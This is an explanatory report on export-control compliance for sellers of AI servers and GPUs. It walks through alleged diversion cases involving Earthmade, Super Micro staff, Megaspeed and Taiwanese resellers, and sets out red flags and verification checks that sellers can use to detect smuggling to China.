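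Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, was also charged in Operation Gatekeeper. He allegedly worked with people who obtained Nvidia GPUs through straw purchasers, meaning buyers who order in their own name for somebody else. According to the charges, they falsely indicated that the chips were for customers in the United States, or in countries that needed no licence. The chips went to several US warehouses, where Gong's workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones that read "SANDKYAN", the name of a fake company. The export papers then described the goods as generic computer parts.

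Covering Katy News reports that an undercover agent watched workers relabel chips at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and that agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. These are allegations against Gong, and the relabelling is not part of what Hsu admitted. A third man, Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed that the inspectors should be told not to mention China. Gong and Yuan were in custody awaiting further proceedings when the U.S. Department of Justice updated its account in January 2026.

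A supplier would not have seen the new labels, but it would have known the warehouse's address. A seller can search its records for other customers that use the same address. Many honest companies share warehouses, so a match proves little, but several new customers who all have H100s delivered to one building in New Jersey may be buying for the same person.

A seller can also ask a domestic buyer whether it plans to export the chips. BIS lists evasiveness on this point as a red flag, but Hsu signed the acknowledgement, which would have reassured a seller looking only for hesitation. His signature was probably more useful to prosecutors, because it helped show that he knew the rule he was breaking. A seller would do better to ask which data centre will house the servers, because it can check the answer.

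### Earthmade's shipments to Malaysia

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, California, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges, which concern more than $300 million worth of servers, in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Lui faces one count each of smuggling, conspiracy to violate export law and conspiracy to launder money. The accounts of the case date from the day of the arrest and the day after, and none reports a plea.

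Unlike Hao Global, Earthmade looked like a company that would buy servers. Its website offered a wide range of them, mostly based on Super Micro's products, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). The Justice Department did not say who made the servers in the indictment. When Kovar's publication called Earthmade for comment, a recording asked callers to leave a message for "Greg". That seems modest for a company that allegedly handled hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware, though a small business can reasonably have such a recording.

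Prosecutors say that from 2023 to 2024 Lui and others gave US manufacturers false documents stating that the servers were going to end users and destinations that needed no licence (IANS, *US man charged in $300 million China tech case*, 2026). The servers allegedly went first to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then on to China.

In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list reportedly showed that the servers contained GPUs that required a licence for export to China.

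- **Declared path:** US manufacturer → Earthmade in California → a permitted end user outside China
- **Alleged actual path:** US manufacturer → Los Angeles → Kuala Lumpur → a buyer in China

Unlike Hao Global's supplier, the manufacturer had papers naming an end user, and it could have contacted that company before releasing the servers. It could also have asked who would receive them in Kuala Lumpur and where they would be installed. Two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, which suggests that the recipient might have been a shipping company.

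After the delivery, the manufacturer could still have asked for a letter from the data centre confirming that the 27 servers had arrived, and held later orders until it came. In March 2024 an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official, in an email the manufacturer had no access to, that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Holding later orders could have mattered, because the 27 servers were worth only about a fortieth of the alleged total and Earthmade allegedly went on receiving money from Malaysia for months after the email.

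The FBI also says that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government, though IANS points out that nobody has proved this in court. The account of the 27 servers describes a sale to "a China-based buyer", which is a less serious claim.

### False end-user papers

An end-user certification can be false in several ways. The end user may not exist. It may be a real company whose name and letterhead somebody copied, and which knows nothing about the order. Or it may be a real company that knowingly signed a false statement, perhaps for a fee.

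A seller can usually catch an invented end user by checking the company register and the address. If somebody has borrowed a real company's name, those details will look right, so the seller has to call the company on a number it found independently and ask about the order. Neither check works if the company takes part in the lie, because it will answer the call and confirm everything. The seller then needs evidence the company doesn't control, such as the data centre's records of the contract and the delivery.

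Another case involved an attempt to buy 750 servers for supposed end users in Thailand. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*, the company selling the servers remarked that the firm of Stanley Yi Zheng, one of the accused, was based in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails. A company spending $170 million on servers would normally want to discuss the configuration, delivery and price, so its absence from the emails was a good reason to doubt that it was the real buyer.

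In early February 2024, the manufacturer of the chips for 600 of the servers also reviewed the order. It could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale did not go through. The review came about four months after the order, so a seller that shipped quickly from stock might already have sent the servers by then.

One company looked at who was on an email, and the other tried to confirm that the customer was real. Neither needed access to bank records or private messages. The manufacturers in the Earthmade case could have made the same checks, though the published accounts do not say whether they did.

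Lying about an end user can also be a crime in the buyer's own country. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. The supplier is the victim in such a fraud case, and the charge doesn't depend on US export law. This gives sellers another reason to get the end user's name in writing, because a local prosecutor may be able to use a false statement even if the buyer never enters the US.

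### Signs in the delivery instructions

A freight forwarder named as the final consignee is a red flag. Most international shipments involve a forwarder, but it is normally listed as an intermediate consignee, with the end user named after it. If no end user is named, the seller doesn't know where the servers will run once they leave the forwarder.

A mail centre is an even stranger final consignee. These shops rent out mailboxes, often with a street address and suite number that make the mailbox look like an office. An eight-GPU server weighs more than 100 kilograms and usually arrives on a pallet, so the seller can ask whether the address has a loading dock. The seller can ask the same about virtual offices and homes.

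Some delivery addresses are in a free trade zone, an area near a port or airport where traders can store goods without formally importing them. Traders use these zones to avoid paying import taxes on goods they intend to send elsewhere. An honest distributor may store servers there for customers in several countries. But if the paperwork lists an end user in the same country as the zone, the seller should ask when the servers will clear customs and who will collect them.

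A distributor that buys standard servers for stock often doesn't know where they will be installed. A missing address is harder to explain for servers built to order, because the builder needs to know about the racks, power supply and cooling at the site. A customer that can specify these but won't give the address is probably hiding the site.

Vague delivery dates are suspicious because idle servers are expensive. If the 27 servers in the Earthmade order lost their value evenly over five years, each month in a warehouse would cost their owner about $127,000. A data centre also has to reserve space, electricity and people to unload the machines. Construction delays are common, so a buyer may well have to change the date, but it should know what is causing the delay. A buyer who will take the servers "whenever they are ready", at any warehouse, may have no site to prepare.

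The next sign is a detour with no commercial reason. It is easy to recognise from the whole journey, but the seller may see only the first part. Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur is a sensible route for servers that will stay in Malaysia, and becomes a detour only if they continue to China. A seller is more likely to notice the detour when the first stop doesn't fit the declared end user, for example if a data centre in Frankfurt wants its American servers delivered to Hong Kong.

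The Frankfurt customer might say that a company in Hong Kong will fit the servers into racks with other equipment before sending them to Germany. This does happen, and the customer should have a contract with that company and a booking for the shipment to Germany. But the EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the stop itself could require a licence. If the customer says the route is cheaper, the seller can get its own quote for direct delivery and compare.

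Packaging requests can reveal that goods are going further than the buyer has declared. Most countries require exporters to treat wooden crates against insects and stamp them to show it, and goods going by sea often need protection from moisture. Servers travelling by lorry from North Carolina to Texas need neither. A domestic buyer who asks for both should be able to say why, though many manufacturers use treated crates for every order for simplicity. A request to leave the maker's name off the boxes is harder to interpret, because some companies ask for plain boxes to deter thieves, but plain boxes also help a buyer who plans to lie about the contents.

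Buyers often choose their own freight forwarder because they have a contract with one or can get a better price. The seller then no longer knows where the goods go after the forwarder collects them, and the forwarder may prepare the export papers. The seller can require, as a condition of sale, proof of delivery from the final site and a copy of the air waybill, which lists the consignee and the destination airport. If the air waybill lists a different consignee from the end-user certification, the seller should ask why before shipping anything else to that customer.

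### Singapore and Malaysia as ordinary trading hubs

Sellers and their customers can object that a route through Singapore or Malaysia proves very little. Singapore has one of the world's busiest ports, and Nvidia's billing figures suggest that many companies place orders through offices there. Malaysia has a large data-centre industry, much of it in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore. Most of the servers that pass through either country may be going where their papers say. A seller that treated the route as suspicious in itself would question every customer who used it and still miss a smuggler who shipped through another country, such as Japan.

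The objection is right that a route alone doesn't prove smuggling. Sellers can't learn from the smuggling cases how much honest trade uses the same airports, because prosecutors have no reason to describe it. EconoTimes compared five US prosecutions and found transit points in Southeast Asia but also companies that appeared legitimate, so a seller can't judge a sale by a familiar route or a respectable buyer alone.

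But the authorities in both countries also think that diversion through their territory is a real problem. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports wider investigations there and charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. A seller can reasonably ask more questions about an order to Kuala Lumpur than about one to Oslo, as long as a customer with good answers can still buy.

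Two hypothetical Malaysian companies each order 27 H100 servers, to be flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The servers in each order draw about 270 kilowatts, or 350 with cooling and losses. The first company has a contract for 400 kilowatts at a data centre in Johor. The data centre confirms the contract and gives the date when its staff will unload the servers. The forwarder's papers list the data centre as the final address.

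The second company gives the address of a shipping company's warehouse near the airport. It says it is still choosing a site and will send that site's address after the servers arrive. Its end-user certification names a research institute, but every email comes from the shipping company.

The two orders would look the same on a list of flights. Both now need a BIS licence, since Malaysia is one of the five countries in the November 2026 rule. The first company already has most of the facts the seller would want for an application. The seller shouldn't apply for a licence for the second order until it has spoken to the research institute directly and a data centre has confirmed that it expects the servers.

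## Super Micro: installation, inspection and the seller's own staff

A data centre's confirmation protects a seller only if the employee who asks for it wants an honest answer. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro, the California server maker that had also dealt with ALX, with conspiring to send the company's servers to China. They say he and a colleague knew where the servers were going and tried to hide this from the company's compliance staff.

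### The charges of March 2026

The co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, sat on the board and ran business development. Prosecutors also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, identified only as "Company-1", order servers in its name. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

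Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1. Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false documents presenting Company-1 as the end user to get the orders approved inside Super Micro.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of working with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough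 data-centre space.

The servers would have needed a lot of space. At $281,000 each, the price in the Earthmade order, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers, which would draw about 89 megawatts before cooling. Newer servers cost more, so there were probably fewer of them, but they also use more power. Few landlords in Southeast Asia could house a tenant of that size, and a compliance officer could have called them without going through Chang or Company-1.

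Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company said on the day of the arrests (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later wrote that the men had deceived the company and broken its policies. Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation that also covers the company's trade compliance programme. Gerut (2026) notes that Super Micro had broken export-control rules before.

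### Replicas at two inspections

In August 2025 Super Micro audited the servers that Company-1 was supposed to be storing. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, or "dummy" servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly put labels and serial-number stickers on some of the same replicas and packed them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. The August audit had evidently not exposed the replicas, since they were still in use in December.

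A replica can pass an inspection in which someone counts boxes and compares stickers with an invoice, but not one in which the inspector turns the machine on. A working server reports its serial number and those of its GPUs through its own software. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips also each hold a unique secret key. An inspector can send the GPU a random number and check the signed reply against Nvidia's certificate. The inspector should cut the server off from outside networks during this test, because otherwise it could pass the number to a real GPU elsewhere.

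An inspector doesn't need to test every server. If half of a thousand servers are replicas and the inspector picks 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are real is about one in a million. If only a tenth are replicas, the chance is 12% (0.9^20), and the inspector would have to test about 45 to bring it below 1%. These figures assume that the inspector chooses the servers, and even a large sample proves little if the host chooses them.

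The storage was suspicious too. Most of a year's orders might reasonably pass through a warehouse, but they shouldn't stay there, because servers lose value while they sit unused. At the depreciation rate assumed for the Earthmade servers, $510 million worth would lose $8.5 million each month. An auditor who found servers from the spring still in storage in August could have asked why they hadn't been installed, and checked the explanation with the data centre named in the lease.

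### The guilty plea and the second indictment

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. Sun's plea does not establish that Liaw or Chang is guilty. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), published after the plea, reports that Liaw denies the charges.

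On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman who owns several companies, including one that develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao allegedly paid for servers and arranged their shipment, knowing they were meant for Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Aivres also supplied, and for Megaspeed's customers in China. He allegedly ordered through his own companies to hide who the servers were for. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) lists Liaw as awaiting trial and Chang and Shao as fugitives.

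In *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, Oreskovic (2026) believes this is the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. The new indictment charges only the three men, so Super Micro is still not a defendant, and neither is Megaspeed. Megaspeed has said its business is lawful.

The most useful allegation for other sellers is that Super Micro's checks blocked a customer and Liaw then tried to get around them. Super Micro stopped doing business with Megaspeed around late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press, CNBC and the Justice Department. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order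 more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) also describes the Japanese front company and adds that some of the servers had Blackwell chips.

The compliance staff would have known about the hold but not the texts. They could have seen a very large order arrive from Japan soon after they had blocked a very large customer in Singapore. BIS's red flag for a new customer that wants what a listed company had ordered follows the same reasoning, and a seller can extend it to customers that its own staff have blocked. For some months after a hold, compliance staff can compare new orders with the blocked ones by quantity, configuration and delivery date, and check whether the same salesperson brought in both.

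### What installation and support can reveal

Large AI servers normally come with several services. The maker's engineers may install the machines, connect the network and run them at full load for a few days to find faulty parts. They may also train the operator's staff. The maker then provides software updates, replacement parts under warranty and perhaps a maintenance contract. Through each service, the seller learns something about where the servers are, so a buyer who doesn't intend to run them at the declared site has a reason to decline the services.

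The Super Micro case is good evidence for only some of these warning signs. The published accounts describe controlled visits and staged storage, but not a customer refusing installation or making a suspicious warranty claim. The table separates what prosecutors allege from what BIS advises.

| Sign | What it could look like in a GPU sale | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer declines installation, training or maintenance | A first-time buyer wants 100 servers left at a loading dock | BIS guidance alone |
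| Someone requests service for goods that lacked a licence | A warranty claim comes from China for a server sold to a customer in Malaysia | BIS guidance alone |
| Someone requests service for altered goods | A server sold with weaker chips arrives for repair with H100s inside | BIS guidance alone |
| The buyer never asks for support | A year passes without one failed part | Neither; it follows from how often hardware fails |
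| The buyer refuses or controls visits | The customer decides when auditors come and what they open | The Super Micro case, for controlled visits |
| The servers stay in storage | Auditors find them in a warehouse months after delivery | The Super Micro case |

Sellers can act more easily on an outright refusal of inspection than on a visit the customer controls. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its do-not-ship list in June 2025 after Megaspeed, according to Nvidia's chief executive, would not open some boxes. Company-1 allegedly let the auditors in, which must have looked like cooperation.

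A warranty claim from the wrong country is strong evidence of diversion, because the serial number shows whom the seller sold the machine to. But smugglers have good reason not to make one. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) said the company gives no service or support for diverted systems. The owner in China could use an independent repairer, or return the broken part to the original buyer, who could then claim from the declared address. The support team may still notice signs of diversion in the diagnostic files that come with that claim, such as a clock set to Chinese time or network settings that don't match the site. Either can have an innocent cause, but the team can ask for a video call from beside the rack to check.

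Silence is harder to interpret, but a seller can estimate how likely it is to occur by chance. Suppose 3% of GPUs fail each year. A customer with 100 eight-GPU servers (800 GPUs) should expect about 24 failures a year. If failures are independent, the chance of a year with none is practically zero, so a silent customer is repairing the servers some other way, has not turned them on, or no longer has them. A customer with ten servers should expect two or three failures, and about one such customer in eleven would have none by luck. The seller should therefore telephone large customers that report no failures, but need not follow up with small ones.

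Many sellers keep support records and export records in separate systems, so a technician who receives a claim may see only that the warranty is valid. If the support software also shows the declared end user and country, the technician can notice that they don't match the claim before sending a part to somebody who shouldn't have the server.

### Honest reasons to decline service

Some of the best customers want little help with installation or maintenance. A large cloud company may have installed tens of thousands of servers, and its own engineers will work faster than a visiting team. Smaller companies may rent space in a data centre whose technicians handle repairs, or hire a specialist firm to build the whole cluster. Banks and government agencies may keep outsiders away from machines that hold confidential data. A young company that has spent all its money on GPUs may decide to do without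 a maintenance contract.

The seller can usually confirm these explanations in a day or two. An operator with its own engineers can put one on the phone and name an existing site where the seller, or another supplier, has seen its machines. A customer that relies on the data centre's technicians or a specialist firm will have a contract with them, and the seller can ask the data centre or firm directly whether it expects these servers. A bank that will not let strangers near live data can allow an escorted visit before it loads any onto the servers.

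Sellers can also ask which services the customer is declining. Large operators that do their own repairs generally turn down the labour but keep the parts warranty, because a single failed GPU can cost tens of thousands of dollars to replace. Few companies that mean to run the hardware for years give up both without asking for a discount.

The seller could require an engineer's visit to switch on the servers for every order above a certain size. Honest customers would lose a few hours, and the sales team wouldn't have to accuse anyone. This would not have been enough in the Super Micro case if Chang could choose the engineer.

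### When the sales staff gain from the sale

Most red flags reach a company through its sales staff, who meet the customer, hear the explanation and decide whether to mention anything odd. Their pay or standing often depends on closing the deal, so even an honest salesperson may accept a weak answer too quickly. There is also a risk that a dishonest salesperson will coach the customer.

Prosecutors say Liaw thanked Shao in April 2025 for "bringing big business". That July, the month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, he allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly to gain early market share. The texts are consistent with an executive chasing revenue for the company he co-founded, and nothing in the published accounts suggests he needed a bribe to motivate him.

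In a Taiwanese case, prosecutors allege that staff acted for personal gain. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, the head of one of Super Micro's distributors, and several others. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes the safeguards they allegedly got around. Buyers of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document the end user and end use, and promise not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies also had to inspect the site.

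A reseller called Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers for a data centre run by Chief Telecom. At about 14 kilowatts each, they would have drawn 1.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. The defendants allegedly knew that the site lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them, hid this, and had the Nvidia manager tell his company that the required verification was complete. Prosecutors say Flying Tiger resold 74 servers to Chinese buyers, 50 of which travelled through Indonesia. The authorities seized the other 56. Flying Tiger's head, who is a fugitive, allegedly received more than $21.2 million. One of the Super Micro managers allegedly agreed to share proceeds with the other.

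These rules were good as written, and a site inspection should have found the missing electricity. But the companies relied partly on their sales staff to inspect, and at least one person who reported on the result allegedly wanted the order to go through. If a compliance officer in another office had asked Chief Telecom's management for the power contract, the defendants would have had to deceive more people. That request might still have failed to expose them, because a project manager at Chief Telecom is among the accused.

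### When an employee's knowledge counts as the company's

US courts generally hold a company responsible for what employees do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. They also tend to treat what an employee learns on the job as the company's knowledge. In the Cadence case, BIS had to assemble facts from several departments. Against Super Micro it would have a simpler argument, because a single senior executive allegedly knew who the real buyer was. This knowledge could matter a great deal, because a sale to a Southeast Asian or Japanese company might have been lawful if nobody at Super Micro had known about China.

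A company can argue that the employee was acting against its interests, and this defense is strongest when the company gained nothing. The Taiwanese prosecutors charged breach of trust and forgery, which fits a case where staff allegedly deceived their employers for private profit. The defense is harder for Super Micro to make because it received about $2.5 billion for the servers, even if Liang is right that the men deceived everyone else there. However, prosecutors can decline to charge a company even when the law allows it, and Super Micro says it is cooperating.

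The purpose of separating sales from compliance is to give the decision to ship to someone who loses nothing by refusing. The separation does not change whose knowledge counts, and using it to keep bad news from compliance would be self-blinding.

For that to work, no sales manager, however senior, must be able to lift a hold. The compliance team should choose the auditor, set the date and contact the data centre without the account manager's help. The team's head should report to the general counsel or the board's audit committee, and nobody on the team should receive a bonus tied to sales. Even this may not be enough, because a compliance officer may hesitate to overrule a director such as Liaw. If the audit committee had to approve the release of any large order after a hold, and give its reasons in writing, such a director would at least have to persuade colleagues who can ask for evidence.

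These arrangements take time, and salespeople will complain that compliance staff who have never met a customer misunderstand ordinary business. They are sometimes right, so compliance should hear their explanation and then check it with somebody else. Separation also does little to stop an order that looks new. If Liaw did move Megaspeed's purchase to a Japanese company, an independent team would have seen a customer with no hold against it. The team would have had to ask that company who was paying, where the thousand servers would run, and whether its engineers could operate them.

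## Megaspeed: a customer that passed Nvidia's review

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Super Micro reportedly stopped supplying in early 2025, had passed Nvidia's customer review more than a year earlier. On 2 December 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions about that review from two committees of the US House of Representatives. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) quotes the main exchange, in which a committee aide pointed out that Megaspeed had reported no revenue at the time and had been transferred to an apparent shell company days earlier. When asked whether Nvidia's checks had found anything significant, Teter replied that "the diligence process did not find any red flags".

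Megaspeed went on to become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). It reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years and is now under criminal investigation in the United States (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). In November 2026 BIS put it on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not claim any diversion had occurred.

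### How the company changed hands and grew

Much of the early history comes from Singapore company filings examined by Reuters, whose report appears in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The main sources on the investigations are a joint US statement quoted in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) and the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The later import figures come from Malaysian trade records described in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

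| Date | Event | Who could have known at the time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | The company registers in Singapore as 7Road International | Anyone who looked up its filings | AsiaOne |
| March 2023 | It changes its name to Megaspeed International | Anyone who looked up its filings | AsiaOne |
| October 2023 | Swiftdata, now Megaspeed's sole owner, registers in Singapore | Anyone who looked up its filings | AsiaOne |
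| Probably late 2023 | Nvidia reviews Megaspeed and finds no red flags | Nvidia and Megaspeed | The Straits Times |
| 2024 | Megaspeed's assets grow from $33 million to $3 billion and its revenue from zero to $294 million | Suppliers, from the size of the orders | AsiaOne |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department begins an investigation | US officials | The Business Times |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin their own | Singapore officials | Ministry of Home Affairs |
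| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Nvidia | The Business Times |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Nvidia, and anyone it told | The Business Times |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS carries out a post-shipment check at Megaspeed | US and Singapore officials, and Megaspeed | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia | Anyone with access to the trade records | Stanciuc |
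| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | Everyone | Bot Mutiny |

The date of Nvidia's review is uncertain. A Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today puts Nvidia's approval within four days of Megaspeed's creation in 2023, although the company had existed under another name since 2015. The two accounts are consistent if "creation" refers to the change of owner, which the committee aide also placed days before the review. In that case, the apparent shell company was probably Swiftdata, and the review took place no earlier than October 2023.

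### What Nvidia could have known in 2023

When Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed in 2023, BIS had not yet written the red flags that fit the company best. The eleven flags for advanced chips date from May 2025, and the general list's entry on unclear owners and users dates from December 2024, so it would be unfair to judge the review against either. But the general list had included customers with little or no business background since the 1990s, and that entry fits a company with no revenue, a new name and a new owner. Nvidia would have had to ask questions, though it could still have sold to Megaspeed if the answers resolved the concern.

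Teter's description of what the process found leaves open whether Nvidia's reviewers knew about the missing revenue and the new owner. They may have known both facts and considered them normal for a start-up, or they may never have looked. The difference matters under BIS's definition of knowledge, but even an honest oversight would embarrass Nvidia, because anyone could have read the filings. None of the published accounts mentions a charge against Nvidia over these sales.

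Nvidia also had to know who ultimately owned Megaspeed to determine whether its sales to the company required a licence. Sales of advanced GPUs to Singapore and Malaysia did not yet require one, but the October 2023 revision of the chip controls extended the licence requirement to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent almost anywhere outside the United States.

Much of what now looks worst about Megaspeed emerged after Nvidia reviewed it in 2023. The company refused an inspection in 2025, and BIS listed it in 2026. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, found corporate records connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a web of companies. Journalists published this three years after the review, when they already knew which company to investigate. Past investment also doesn't show who controlled Megaspeed when it bought the chips.

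### Age and purchase history

BIS advises sellers to check whether a new customer was founded after October 2022, when the controls began. It lists this as a due diligence step rather than a red flag, probably because many honest AI companies are young. Megaspeed, which dates from 2015, would have passed this check, as would Hao Global, despite its ten inactive years.

A seller can learn more from the same filings by reading the company's whole history. It should look for changes of name, owner and directors shortly before the first order, and check the age of the parent company. Swiftdata was founded a year after the controls began. The former name was also worth searching, because 7Road is the name of a Chinese online-games company, and a reviewer would have had good reason to ask whether the two were connected.

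Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023, so it had almost certainly not been running a large GPU business before October 2022. It would therefore raise the chip guidance's red flag on purchase history, but so do most genuine AI companies. A seller can learn more from a sudden jump in orders by comparing it with the customer's finances. Megaspeed raised $10 million in 2023, according to the cash-flow figures in AsiaOne. That would have bought about 44 eight-GPU servers at $227,000 each, the price in the case of the invented Thai end users. A year later, Megaspeed had $3 billion in assets.

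The same accounts show that it spent only $844,555 of cash on investments in 2024. Companies can acquire equipment without paying upfront, for example by leasing it or buying on credit, and a cloud provider's customers may prepay. But somebody had to risk a great deal of money on a company with almost no history. A supplier could see how large the orders were, so it could have asked who was taking that risk long before the accounts appeared.

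Whether Megaspeed has a thin online presence is harder to judge. Its website advertises access to two of Nvidia's server systems and calls the company an Nvidia Cloud Partner. When reporters visited its Singapore office in November 2026, the doors were locked, and neighbours had not seen anyone come or go for months, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). The registered address of a Thai affiliate was a two-desk office in a coworking space. However, these visits came three years after the review and during a scandal, and a cloud company's engineers may work at its data centres instead.

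A reviewer in 2023 could have learned more by trying to become a Megaspeed customer. A working cloud company has prices, technical documentation and somebody who can set up an account. If Megaspeed had none of these yet, it could have explained when it expected to open and shown contracts with its first customers.

### Who owned and ran Megaspeed

Public filings list Swiftdata as Megaspeed's owner and the same two Singapore citizens as the only officers of both companies. One of them, Tan Yong Peng, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October 2023 and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. The other is the company secretary, who has the same address as Swiftdata. According to media reports cited by AsiaOne, Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, stopped being Megaspeed's managing director in November 2023 after eight months.

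On paper, she had left the company's management soon after it got a new owner. But the Ministry of Home Affairs says she was chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" when Singapore investigated the company in 2025. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence over the suspected false declarations. They did conclude that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. No court has ruled on the police assessment.

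A seller relying on the filings would therefore have screened Swiftdata and two local officers, and might have missed someone who helped control the company. Filings can look like this for ordinary reasons. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, so foreign founders often hire a local professional who serves on many boards. They may also use the company secretary's address until they have an office. Setting up a holding company shortly before a large investment is also common, because it gives investors something to buy shares in.

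Under any of these arrangements, a seller can still ask who makes the decisions. Singapore companies must keep a register of the people who ultimately control them. The register is not public, but a customer can provide a copy. The seller can also ask who appoints the directors, who can sign for the bank account, and who negotiated the order. If the company's filings list no post for the person negotiating a billion-dollar purchase, the customer should be able to explain why.

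BIS treats it as a red flag when a customer refuses to say where its ultimate parent is headquartered or gives an incomplete answer. Naming an immediate owner such as Swiftdata is not enough, because Swiftdata is a Singapore company whose shareholders could be anywhere. The seller has to trace the ownership up to a person, a government or a company with widely held shares. BIS's November 2026 rule also requires sellers to check for indirect control, so a chain that ends with a director who owns nothing is still incomplete.

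### A cloud provider that cannot say where its users are

The chip guidance's red flag for cloud providers that cannot rule out Chinese users did not exist when Nvidia first reviewed Megaspeed. Renting GPUs to such users was largely lawful then, so a provider might have had commercial reasons for not naming its customers. BIS now also suggests that sellers ask for a signed statement that the provider isn't training AI models for companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

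How much a provider knows about its customers depends on its business. A company that sells computing time by the hour to thousands of small customers may know little more than their email addresses and bank cards. Login locations are of limited help, because users can route their traffic through another country, and a subsidiary may really be working in a different country from its parent. A wholesale provider may rent whole clusters to a few tenants under long contracts. It knows their legal names and how many chips each one uses, and it can ask them to name their ultimate parent companies.

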